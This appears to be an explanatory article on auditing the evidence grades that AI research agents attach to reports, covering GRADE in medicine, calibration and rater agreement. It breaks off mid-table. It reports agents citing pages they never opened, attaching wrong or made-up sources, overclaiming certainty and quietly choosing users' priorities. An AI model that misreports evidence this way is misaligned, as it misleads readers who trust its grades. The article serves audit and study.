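# Evidence grading by autonomous research agents and how to audit it

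## What an agent claims when it grades a source

A research agent is an AI system that plans its own searches, reads sources, sometimes runs experiments, and writes a report or recommendation. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all sell one. Some agents attach an evidence grade to their advice. The grade is a label or score, such as "strong" or "high certainty", for how strongly the evidence supports a stated claim. The practice comes from medicine, where guideline writers have rated evidence for decades and now most often use a system called GRADE. A grade lets readers skip the sources, so a wrong grade is hard to notice. An auditor has to retrace the agent's steps and check what each contributed to the grade.

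### From question to graded recommendation

Those steps are search, read, extract, label and write. Agents rarely run through them just once in order. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, describes current systems as converging on a loop in which the agent plans, retrieves, reads and updates its knowledge, then repeats until it has enough to write.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines search as a command that returns titles, web addresses and snippets (short extracts of page text), and fetch as a separate command that returns the page itself. An agent can therefore cite a page it has never opened, and often does. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined the logs of two agents that had each written 65 reports. The agent running on OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened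 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and the one running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked mostly from snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly a hundred words. A snippet of that length can hold a headline result, but rarely the sample size or the limitations as well.

When an agent opens a page, it or a helper model extracts the passages that bear on the question. *Dr.Credit* (2026) prints the instructions for one such agent, which must back every non-trivial factual claim with evidence from pages it has visited. A separate template takes the page content and the agent's current goal and produces the extract. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that hands sub-questions to subagents, which search in parallel and send back condensed findings. So the agent that writes the report may be working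 from a summary of a page.

Labelling seems to have the least settled procedure. For *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of evidence on AI programming systems, Jarmak (2026) used software to propose a grade for each extracted claim, ran further passes to challenge the grades, and took the lower grade in ambiguous cases. Jarmak personally made every final decision. An agent that grades alone may choose a label such as "strong" as it writes, with no separate step to propose or review the grade.

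Writing is the last step, though some systems add citations afterward. Anthropic's lead agent passes its findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to find where citations belong. A link placed this way points to a document that appears to support the sentence, but the sentence may have come from a different document.

### Five assertions in one line

Suppose an agent recommends that a company adopt code review, the practice of having a second programmer read each change before it goes into the product. The recommendation rests on this line, which is invented, as is the study in it:

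> Strong evidence: code review cuts defects by 48.7% (Smith 2021).

An agent that writes this line makes five claims: the work exists; it reports this finding; the number is correct and no more precise than the data allow; the evidence justifies the grade "strong"; and the finding applies to the decision at hand.

There may be no Smith 2021. A citation to a work that does not exist is a fabricated reference, and the awkward thing about it is that the claim can still be true. Another paper might report the same reduction, to the same decimal, from an excellent experiment. (A fabricated reference does take one other assertion down with it, since a paper that does not exist reports nothing. Otherwise the five can fail separately.)

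Suppose an agent cites Smith 2021, and the paper turns out to be a survey of how programmers feel about code review. This is a wrong-source citation, a real work that does not support the claim attached to it. Checking that the link opens will not catch this. In a milder version, the source supports a narrower claim. Singha Roy and colleagues give the example of an agent that wrote that models based on self-attention, the mechanism behind most language models, need "substantially fewer parameters". The cited documents showed only that some image models of this kind do well with less training compute in particular comparisons. Those models' parameter counts were often comparable or larger.

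The 48.7% figure could have either of two problems. It could be a misattributed number, which is a real value reported for the wrong experiment, metric, group or run. For example, Smith might have reported 48.7% for the time it took to find a defect, or for one team out of six. The other problem is overprecision, where the agent copies the figure correctly but it has more digits than the data support. Suppose Smith counted 76 defects in unreviewed code and 39 in the same amount of reviewed code. The reduction is 1 − 39/76, or 48.7%. But defect counts vary by chance, and if defects turn up independently of one another, a standard 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 25% to about 65%, so the data support only "roughly half".

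Even when all of that is in order, the label can still be wrong. Smith might have compared teams that chose to adopt code review with teams that did not, when the first group was more careful to begin with. Calling the result strong would then be overclaiming, or stating a conclusion more strongly than the certainty of the evidence allows. Jarmak rechecked twelve grades, ten of them "strong" grades that rested on a single synthesis, and lowered six. In those six, the source had demonstrated a hazard or a related result, but the grade was given to the proposed remedy. Jarmak picked the twelve because they looked doubtful, so half is not a general error rate.

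When an agent grades a source, the claim it most often leaves unstated is that the finding applies to the user's situation. If Smith studied payment software at a bank and the reader has two programmers building a prototype, the finding may be sound but irrelevant. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, show how much of this an agent decides for the user. They asked two agents to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, in some runs with special attention to long-term growth. Six of the reports from those runs named a company with stronger growth prospects. The four from the OpenAI-based agent considered risk or predictability and chose Microsoft, while the two from the Anthropic-based agent used the pace of growth and chose Alphabet. Neither agent asked what the user meant. This was one task with six runs per condition, and Sharma and Suchdev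 did not check the reports' financial claims. Even so, both answers could rest on accurate figures, and a reader who verified every figure might still not have an answer to the question they meant to ask.

### Source quality, claim certainty and agent confidence

The word "strong" in the invented line is also ambiguous, since it could describe Smith's study, the claim about code review, or how sure the agent was when it wrote the sentence.

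Source quality describes how well a single document's authors designed, ran and reported their study. A large part of it is risk of bias, the chance that flaws in design or conduct distorted the result. Certainty applies to a claim and depends on all the relevant evidence. Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023), in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, distinguish the two in medicine, as does GRADE. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes GRADE's definition of certainty as the "extent of our confidence that the estimates of the effect are correct".

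A faultless experiment on eight programmers leaves a claim about code review uncertain, while several imperfect studies that agree might make it fairly certain if each has a different flaw. A reader also can't infer a study's quality from the name of its design. Kolaski and colleagues point out that even trained methodologists apply terms such as "cohort" and "case control" inconsistently, and that the terms hide the features that make a study prone to bias. This matters when an agent works from a snippet, which may contain little more than a design label and the name of a journal. Jarmak's rule is to grade a specific claim, never the venue that published it.

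An agent's confidence describes the agent rather than its sources. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) presents an agent that produces a confidence score at every step of its search. The paper interprets the score as a measure of how consistently and sufficiently the evidence gathered so far supports the current conclusion, not as the probability that the final answer is correct. An agent that has found five pages repeating one press release could score high on this measure even though its sources are poor and the claim is still very uncertain.

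### Who relies on the grade

According to Anthropic, the most common use of its research feature is developing software systems (10%), followed by professional and technical content (8%) and business strategy (8%). Many readers of the reports are therefore probably engineers and managers with a decision to make. The Anthropic-based agent in Sharma and Suchdev's study cited an average of 35 sources per report, which would take almost six hours to check at ten minutes each.

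Even a reader with six hours could not see all of the work. The reader needs provenance, the recorded path from a claim back to the passage, data or run it came from. The OpenAI-based agent's citation records held only the address of each document, often a long company filing, so nothing tied a given sentence to a given passage. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue for claim-level auditability in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. They note that a log records queries, retrieved papers and executed code, but not why the agent took a passage as support. In their account, tracing claims back to their support takes the reader more effort than the reading itself.

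Most readers do not try to check the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, yet their hover rate was only about 22% and their click rate about 12%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but professionals report similar habits. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers and found that 39 of 94 authors said they copy ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly.

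The best evidence on trust comes from Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links to an AI search answer raised people's trust in it, and invalid or hallucinated links raised it as much as valid ones. Using coloured highlighting to show the system's confidence lowered trust, whether that confidence was high or low. Li and Aral did not test evidence grades, but if grades affect trust the way links do, an unjustified grade of "strong" will raise trust about as much as a justified one.

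### Calibration

A reader who cannot check every grade can still ask how often the agent's grades are correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that turn out correct.

Suppose an agent makes 200 claims, marking 100 of them "90% confident" and the other 100 "60% confident". An auditor checks them all and finds that 72 of the first hundred and 58 of the second are correct. The agent is overconfident by 18 points at 90% but nearly calibrated at 60%, where it is off by 2. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each group. Here it is 10 points, or 0.10, while a perfectly calibrated agent would score 0.

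A calibration error of zero is not enough to make an agent's confidence useful. This agent got 130 of its 200 claims right, or 65%. If it had written "65% confident" beside every claim, its calibration error would have been zero, but those figures would not have helped the reader tell which claims to doubt.

Evidence grades are harder to calibrate than percentages because a grade like "strong" doesn't specify how often such claims should hold. Unless the agent's makers state that share, an auditor can only test whether strong claims hold more often than moderate ones. The auditor also needs to know which claims are correct. Yuan and colleagues observe that this is feasible for questions with known answers but largely infeasible for open-ended reports, which have no answer key. They therefore had their agent split a report into smaller questions, and measured its calibration on a separate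 benchmark of search questions. Its normalized calibration error was 0.34, still far from zero but lower than the 0.36 to 0.53 of six older general-purpose models.

### Cohen's kappa

A person or an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether an output meets a criterion) has to read the source to judge whether an assertion like "this source supports this claim" is correct. Before relying on these verdicts, an auditor wants to know whether two raters would reach the same ones. The percentage of verdicts on which raters agree overstates how reliable they are when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

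Jarmak works through an example with the counts below. Imagine two raters who each check the same 100 citations:

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: supported | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: not supported | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 citations, so observed agreement is 90%. But each rater answers "supported" 90% of the time. If they handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say "supported" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of citations and "not supported" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone would give 82% agreement. The formula, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* sets it out, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable:

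κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

The table shows why 0.44 is the less misleading figure. An audit is meant to find doubtful citations, and the two raters agreed on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them doubted.

If both raters had marked every citation "supported", they would have agreed on 100% of them, but kappa would be undefined because expected agreement would also be 100%. Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so values from different sets of material are not directly comparable. Jarmak holds that no universal threshold exists. Using clear rules, Sharma and Suchdev independently labelled 90 search queries and reached a kappa of 1.00 on whether a query concerned growth and 0.84 on whether it concerned resilience.

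Two raters can also have a high kappa and both be wrong. If they read only the abstract of each paper, they will agree that many citations support the claims they are cited for when the full text does not.

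## How medicine grades evidence

The simplest way to grade medical evidence is to rank study designs. Randomised trials, which assign treatment at random, rank near the top. Studies that observe treated and untreated patients without assigning treatment rank below them, and reports with no comparison group rank lower still. Doctors had hierarchies of this kind, such as the Oxford levels, before GRADE existed.

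A study's design turned out to be a poor guide to how trustworthy its results are. A randomised trial can lose track of half its patients, and some questions don't need a comparison group. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy. Within 30 days, 1.64 in every 1,000 went into hospital with bleeding and 0.85 with a perforation. These events are so rare in people who have not had the procedure that a control group would have added almost nothing. The paper considers the estimates as trustworthy as those from a rigorous randomised trial, although a ranking by design would have put the study near the bottom.

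GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) began in 2000 as an informal collaboration among people unhappy with the existing grading systems. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, one aim was to reduce the confusion that so many systems had caused, and more than 120 organisations now endorse or use GRADE. Study design still sets the starting level. Reviewers then move the rating down or up and must give a reason for each move.

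### One outcome and one threshold at a time

GRADE reviewers rate all the evidence about a treatment's effect on one outcome, such as deaths within a year, rather than rating each study or the treatment itself. They then rate the evidence for the next outcome separately. The evidence usually comes from a systematic review, which gathers the studies on a question by a stated method, and often from a meta-analysis, which pools their results into one estimate. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, allows up to seven outcomes in its summary tables. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that if readers need a single overall rating, it is usually the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision.

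Reviewers also have to state what they are certain of. The GRADE Working Group now defines certainty of evidence as certainty that the true effect "lies on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range". *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing one of two thresholds, either no effect or the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change in an outcome that patients would consider important.

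The threshold reviewers choose can change the grade. In one meta-analysis of patients with pneumonia, corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. If reviewers ask whether the drugs prevent any deaths, they have no reason to rate the evidence down for imprecision, because the whole interval is above zero. The same is true if they ask whether the drugs prevent at least 5 deaths per 1,000. If they ask whether the drugs prevent at least 10, they rate the evidence down one level, because part of the interval is below 10. An auditor who sees only "high certainty" beside a number can't tell which threshold the reviewers used.

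### Risk of bias and the RoB 2 tool

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low certainty because of confounding. People who receive a treatment tend to differ from those who do not, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of the difference. For both kinds of evidence, reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. A serious concern usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one can lower it by two.

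Risk of bias takes the most work because reviewers have to assess every study before they can judge the whole body of evidence. For randomised trials the leading tool is Cochrane's RoB 2. It has five domains:

- the randomisation process
- deviations from the intended treatment
- missing outcome data
- measurement of the outcome
- selection of the reported result

Within each domain, the reviewer answers signalling questions, which are narrow questions about what happened in the trial. An algorithm converts the answers into a judgement of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". A trial counts as low risk overall only if all five domains are judged low risk (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*).

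A RoB 2 judgement covers one outcome of a trial. If the people recording results know who received the drug, that knowledge may bias their ratings of patients' symptoms but is unlikely to affect a count of deaths. Reviewers also have to decide whether to assess the effect of being assigned to a treatment or the effect of actually taking it, because the questions in the second domain depend on that choice.

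*Core GRADE 4* gives a procedure for moving from single trials to the body of evidence, based on each trial's weight in the pooled estimate. If trials at high risk of bias dominate, with roughly 55% to 65% of the weight or more, reviewers pool everything and usually rate down. Otherwise they compare the results of the high-risk and low-risk trials. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, treated patients left hospital 1.0 day sooner in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days sooner in the high-risk trials. The reviewers discarded the high-risk trials, kept the smaller estimate and did not rate down. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers would have kept all the trials and still not rated down, because agreement suggests that the flaws had little effect on the results.

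The direction of a bias also matters. Unblinded doctors are likely to blame a new drug for symptoms that would have occurred anyway. Unblinded malaria trials found no increase in side effects from adding the drug primaquine. Because this bias would tend to inflate side effects, the lack of blinding made that conclusion safer, and the reviewers did not change the evidence rating.

### The other four reasons to rate down

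Inconsistency means that studies of the same question give results that differ enough to matter. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) is about this problem. Reviewers should write down possible explanations in advance, such as dose or patients' age, and then test whether those explain the differences.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the evidence and the question. Reviewers describe both by population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). Suppose the question concerns elderly patients. If the trials enrolled both old and young people, reviewers can check whether the effect differs between them. If the trials enrolled only young people, reviewers must reason from biology or from similar conditions, which Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) describe in *Core GRADE 5* as less secure. They consider differences in population the least likely to justify rating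 down, because relative effects seldom vary much between groups of patients. They consider surrogate outcomes, such as bone density in place of fractures, the most likely to justify it, because improving the surrogate often fails to help patients.

Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. Reviewers rate down once if the confidence interval crosses the threshold, as in the pneumonia example, and usually twice if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. A review of vasculitis estimated that a lower dose of corticosteroids prevented 21 deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more, so the reviewers rated the evidence down from high to low for imprecision alone.

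Reviewers also check for results that look too good, because large effects are unusual in randomised trials and early reports of them often fail to replicate. When the relative reduction in risk exceeds about 30% to 40%, reviewers compare the total number of patients with the number a single well-planned trial would need to detect a modest effect. If the total is smaller, they lower the rating even though the confidence interval does not cross the threshold.

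Publication bias is harder to judge because the evidence for it is missing by definition. The best-documented case in *Core GRADE 4* is a set of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published and 11 were published as positive. Someone who read every published paper would therefore have counted 48 positive results among 51 trials (94%), while the agency counted 38 among 74 (51%).

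Reviewers who lack a regulator's files look for indirect signs of publication bias. They may plot each study's result against its precision and look for a gap where small negative studies should be, but statistical tests of such a plot need at least ten studies and produce both false alarms and misses. A set of small trials that all have industry funding is also suspicious. *Core GRADE 4* recommends only two labels for publication bias, "undetected" and "strongly suspected", with no label for "absent".

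### Reasons to rate up

Reviewers can raise the rating of non-randomised evidence from its low starting point if they have found no further problems with it, mainly when the effect is large. They consider adding one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and two if it changes the risk fivefold. These thresholds come from modelling studies, which suggest that confounding is unlikely to produce a twofold effect and very unlikely to produce a fivefold one. In observational studies, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which is enough for one level.

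A dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment produces more of the effect, can also justify rating the evidence up, but it can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

The American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment* lists one more reason to raise the certainty rating: all plausible confounding would have worked against the result. If the sicker patients received the new treatment and still did better, the true benefit is probably at least as large as it looks.

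### An example from high to low

Nortriptyline is an antidepressant that researchers have tested as an aid to giving up smoking. *Core GRADE 5* describes a trial that gave 901 people either nortriptyline or a placebo on top of nicotine replacement. After a year, 11% of the nortriptyline group and 9% of the placebo group had stopped smoking. A systematic review that included further trials put the relative chance of quitting at 1.29, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.72. Its rating goes as follows:

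| Step | Reason | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | The evidence comes from randomised trials | High |
| Down one for indirectness | The question is what the drug does for people who take it, but four weeks after quit day only 59% of the nortriptyline group in the 901-person trial were still taking it, and the other trials raised similar concerns | Moderate |
| Down one for imprecision | The interval includes 1, so the drug may make no difference | Low |

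At the 9% quit rate seen on placebo, the estimate is 26 more quitters per 1,000 people, with an interval from 3 fewer to 65 more. The review concludes that nortriptyline "may" increase quitting.

Now suppose a health service wants to know what would happen if it offered the drug to ordinary smokers, many of whom will stop taking it. Poor adherence is then part of the question, so Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues accept that one might regard the same trial as direct evidence. Imprecision would be the only remaining reason to lower the certainty, and the same data would be rated moderate. An agent that copies "low certainty" from a review into advice for a different reader may therefore give a grade that is too low or too high for that reader's question.

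### Wording, and the strength of a recommendation

Each GRADE level comes with standard wording, which goes back to Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*. For an important benefit, *Core GRADE 2* gives these forms:

| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | Treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | Treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | Treatment may have an important benefit |
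| Very low | We are very uncertain about whether treatment has a benefit |

Each of the top three levels has a corresponding form for "little to no benefit". This distinguishes good evidence that a treatment does little from evidence too poor to show whether it helps, two findings that careless summaries tend to merge.

An auditor can easily check the wording against the grade. A report that grades a claim "low" but says the treatment "reduces" deaths contradicts itself. The wording and the grade are not fully independent, however. When reviewers cannot decide whether to rate down once or twice for imprecision, *Core GRADE 2* suggests asking whether "likely" or "may" would convey the better message, then choosing the level to match.

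The certainty of evidence is separate from the strength of a recommendation. Under GRADE, a recommendation is either strong or conditional (also called weak), and either for or against. The American Heart Association writes "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones. A guideline panel considers the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, how much patients value each outcome, and often costs, fairness and feasibility. GRADE has no level of evidence called "strong", so an agent that writes "strong evidence", as in the invented line about code review, is describing evidence with a term GRADE uses only for recommendations.

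According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), strong recommendations generally need high or moderate certainty evidence, but there are exceptions. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variants became dominant, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised them far less well. Nobody had tested the drugs against the new variants in a trial, so its panel had only very indirect evidence of how they would affect patients. The panel still made a strong recommendation against the drugs, because they were very unlikely to work.

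### How far raters agree, and what a level predicts

Reviewers who follow the same instructions often reach different judgements. *Core GRADE 4* reports that studies have found low agreement between raters using RoB 2, and suggests that its elaborate algorithms and new terminology may make it hard to apply. Its counterpart for non-randomised studies, ROBINS-I, has similar trouble, and review teams often use the first version incorrectly. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues note that assessment takes at least two reviewers and stays partly subjective even with a standard tool. (They compared an older language model, Claude 2, with published Cochrane ratings and found a kappa of 0.22 for the overall judgement.)

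Some of the disagreement comes from rules that GRADE leaves open. Reviewers must decide how many flaws make a study high risk, and *Core GRADE 4* cites one review that required a single flawed item, another that required two out of seven, and a third that required three out of eight. A study with two flawed items would be high risk under the first two rules and low risk under the third. *Core GRADE 4* describes a threshold of one or two as reasonable and anything higher as questionable. It also recommends that teams state their choice, which lets readers see the disagreement but does not resolve it.

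*Core GRADE 2* describes its four certainty levels in words, without frequencies, so an engineer can't learn from it how often "high certainty" findings hold up. On the narrower question of how often risk of bias leads to actual bias, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues write, "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know." It seems safest to treat a GRADE level as a structured expert opinion with stated reasons, which an auditor can check even if nobody can say how often findings at that level hold up.

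### Criticisms and the 2025 simplification

A common objection to GRADE is that it presents opinion as method. Its developers mostly concede that the ratings involve opinion. Guyatt (2011), in *GRADE guidelines 1*, says the system is transparent and structured but admits that judgement remains. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page from the team behind the 2025 version, describes ratings in an answer to a user as the "educated, thoughtful gestalts" of the people who make them. This defence is fair when a panel publishes its reasons, but it offers much less to someone who receives only the rating.

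Another objection is that people use GRADE to make bad studies look respectable. A BMJ reader raised it in a letter responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues, 2025). To guard against misuse, the GRADE Working Group sets minimum requirements for anyone who claims to have used GRADE. Reviewers must consider every domain explicitly, rate each important outcome, and describe the evidence and how they found it. An agent that prints "GRADE: moderate" after reading a few search results would fail most of these requirements.

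Complaints about complexity have changed GRADE more than any others. *Why Core GRADE is needed* acknowledges that two decades of papers had left users with out-of-date and poorly organised guidance. The response was Core GRADE, a series of seven BMJ articles published from April to June 2025. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) explains that it covers the judgements needed to compare care options and make recommendations for individual patients. It is limited to comparisons of one treatment with one alternative. Reviewers classify each study as having low or high risk of bias, choose between two thresholds where earlier guidance had more, and follow flow charts for most decisions.

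The Core GRADE series has not ended the confusion over versions. Its authors worked independently of the GRADE Working Group, which has not formally endorsed the series. The group has a new manual, the GRADE Book, which has been replacing its *GRADE Handbook* since 2024. Cochrane (2025) describes the book as containing major changes based on decision thresholds. The two versions can conflict. Core GRADE gives two reasons to rate up and leaves out opposing confounding, which the Working Group requires reviewers to consider. Any claim to have used GRADE should therefore specify the version.

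### Does it transfer to technical questions?

In the invented study of code review, the evidence starts at low certainty if the teams chose for themselves whether to adopt the practice. Smith's defect counts give a ratio of 0.51, which just misses the 0.5 needed for rating up. Because the careful teams are all in one group, a reviewer would probably rate the claim very low. Applying the result to a different kind of software could only reduce certainty further. The agent wrote "strong evidence", but a GRADE reviewer would write something close to "we are very uncertain".

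Much technical evidence is gathered differently from medical evidence. Machine learning researchers rarely assign people at random, but they can run two systems on the same inputs, whereas a doctor cannot test two treatments separately on the same case of pneumonia. Using the same inputs removes the confounding that makes observational studies start with a rating of low. But the researchers usually choose the rival system themselves, may tune their own more carefully, and may be testing on questions that a model saw during training.

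Indirectness applies to benchmarks in almost the same way as it does to medical evidence. A benchmark score is a surrogate outcome, because the user wants software that works in their own company and the score may not track that. By the logic of *Core GRADE 5*, reviewers should rate the evidence down at least one level unless they have good reason to think that a higher score leads to better results in practice. They should rate it down two levels when the connection is remote.

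Medical trials also sometimes use weak comparators. In one analysis of 49 myeloma trials, 7 (14%) began enrolling patients after a published trial had already shown that another treatment was better than the control. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven.

Technical evidence also ages faster than most medical evidence. The nearest medical parallel is continuous glucose monitors for diabetes, which have changed so quickly that guideline panels sometimes exclude studies of obsolete devices and sometimes keep them but lower their rating of the evidence's certainty. An agent comparing AI models has to make the same choice, and its reader needs to know which it chose.

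*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) applies the whole procedure to machine learning. The review, dated 25 November 2026, covers 2,289 studies of routing, which means deciding which part of an AI system, which model or which agent should handle each input. Grades in this field can soon go out of date, since 81% of the studies date from 2025 or 2026. No standard tool existed for judging risk of bias in such papers, so Mai and colleagues built one with six domains, including whether the comparison with rival systems was fair, whether the paper reported both quality and cost, and whether it showed that the routing itself caused the gain.

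Of the 2,184 studies that made an empirical comparison, 51% were at low risk of bias, 10% raised some concerns and 38% were at high risk. In 12%, the comparisons were at high risk of being unfair. Only 25% gave repeated runs, random seeds or intervals for their main comparisons. The other three quarters gave nothing from which to build a confidence interval, which is a serious obstacle to using GRADE because reviewers judge imprecision from those intervals. Mai and colleagues recorded this problem but did not count it towards a study's overall risk of bias.

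The review then adapted GRADE's five domains to rate its main findings. It gave a moderate rating to the best-supported one, that most routers pick one or a few options instead of blending them all. It rated no comparative claim about performance above low. It claimed that methods which blend components report better quality more often and savings in computation less often, and rated this claim low for routing inside a single model and very low for routing between models. It also claimed that, across 20 families of methods, gains in quality and savings in computation tend not to occur together. The correlation was −0.54 over all the studies but only −0.13 among those with a named journal or conference, and the review rated the claim very low, partly because of inconsistency.

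These ratings look appropriately cautious, but the review gives conflicting accounts of how it reached them. According to its methods section, comparative claims start at low certainty, but according to the caption above the ratings, all ratings start at high and lose one level for each serious concern. The ratings fit the caption. The claim about blending inside a single model has two main concerns, risk of bias and indirectness, which would lower it from high to low. If it had started at low, it would have been rated very low.

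There is also a case for a higher rating. High-risk studies do not dominate this evidence, and leaving them out did not change the direction of any effect. Under *Core GRADE 4*, such agreement is normally a reason not to rate down for risk of bias, although the rule assumes pooled estimates and Mai and colleagues could only count how many studies reported an improvement. If indirectness were the only concern, the same claim would be rated moderate. The same body of evidence can therefore be rated moderate, low or very low under defensible rules.

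The figures for agreement between raters have a similar flaw. In a pilot on 48 studies, two raters gave the same overall risk-of-bias judgement for 77%, a kappa of 0.66. The review describes the raters as automated evaluations in one place and as independent reviewers in another, so these figures cannot be used to measure how well people agree. The GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE approaches" of any kind. Technical fields may have little choice but to modify GRADE, but a reader can check an adapted grade only if whoever assigns it states the starting level and how far each concern lowers the grade, and then applies those rules.

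## How agents grade and combine evidence for technical decisions

No grading system has the standing in engineering that GRADE has in medicine. People who build research agents for technical work write their own rules or let the agent choose the label.

Early programming assistants rarely offered any evidence to grade. Brown and Cusati (2024), in *Exploring the Evidence-Based Beliefs of LLM-Based Programming Assistants*, asked five of them about 17 claims from software engineering research. All five agreed that code review reduces defects, but 64 of all 85 answers gave no clear evidence. Only Blackbox AI regularly named its sources, and just over half of the 162 it named were blog posts or pages from question-and-answer sites. Current research agents cite dozens of sources per report, so their users instead have to judge how strong the combined evidence is. Developers surveyed for *To Copilot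 and Beyond* (2026) wanted AI tools for software architecture to track provenance, indicate when sources may be stale and point out gaps.

### High, medium and low in the KBase atlas

The team at KBase, the US Department of Energy's Systems Biology Knowledgebase, works on Microbial Discovery Forge, an AI system that plans and runs analyses of microbial data and writes up the findings. BERIL Atlas collects those findings into linked pages that agents help maintain. The atlas is small, with 8 claims, 5 research directions and 8 hypotheses, and it covers biology rather than software. It is still a clear example of an evidence grade that comes entirely from written instructions to an agent.

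The instructions are short. The page BERIL Atlas' *Evidence Grading* defines three labels:

- **High:** multiple independent streams of evidence support the claim, or "strong methodological repair" does.
- **Medium:** project outputs support the claim, but it still depends on caveats about coverage, metadata or interpretation.
- **Low:** the claim is a plausible synthesis, prediction or direction that needs explicit testing.

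Any page with numbers, rankings or implications for an intervention must name its source projects and state its caveats. Claims in high-stakes fields also need adversarial or independent review.

The most useful instruction requires the agent to write a hypothesis or direction page, rather than a claim page, when the evidence for a statement is mostly extrapolated. For example, the atlas appears to have no experiments on how bacteria respond to rare-earth elements, so it lists finding the relevant genes by inference from other metals as a research direction. This helps because a reader who ignores confidence labels will still notice that a page is not a claim.

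Low-confidence claims may stay in BERIL Atlas, but readers should treat them as starting points for hypotheses, according to its *Claims* page. The maintainers count low-confidence pages as a "caveat load", described in *Metrics To Watch* as pages that need review before they support major claims. Under the *Atlas Review Queue* guidance, agents should keep conflicts between results visible until a new analysis or experiment settles them.

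The claim page *Lab fitness can predict field ecology* shows the wording these rules produce. Its claim is only that laboratory measurements of bacteria "can sometimes" predict where they live in nature, especially with well-structured environmental metadata. The page lists the projects a reviewer should inspect and includes the question of whether even "can predict" is cautious enough. According to BERIL Atlas' *Review Briefs*, a reviewer might decide that a page is too strong, too vague, missing a confounder, ready for promotion or ready to drive a new analysis.

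The definitions leave a lot to the agent's judgment, however. The claim about laboratory fitness could be rated "high" because several projects support it, or "medium" because it depends on the quality of the metadata, so two agents could follow the instructions faithfully and disagree. The labels also don't correspond to GRADE's levels. Smith's invented study of code review would probably count as "medium" here, because a project output supports the claim with a caveat about interpretation. A GRADE reviewer would probably rate the same claim very low.

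Software can check whether a BERIL Atlas page has the required parts, but not whether its label is right. The atlas's *Agent Maintenance Workflow* warns agents that a page can pass the automatic check and still be scientifically wrong. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) proposes rules for changing labels in engineering models. Every claim would have a status, and the team's method would specify what changes it from "estimated" to "confirmed" or from conditional to universal. An AI system could propose a status, but its contribution would enter the official engineering record only after passing review.

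### Jarmak's four evidence groups

Jarmak's August 2026 monograph has tighter definitions. It draws on 164 scholarly works, 100 practitioner records, 29 benchmark records and 17 cases from Jarmak's own systems, and sorts the evidence into four groups. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Group | What belongs in it | Example for code review |
|---|---|---|
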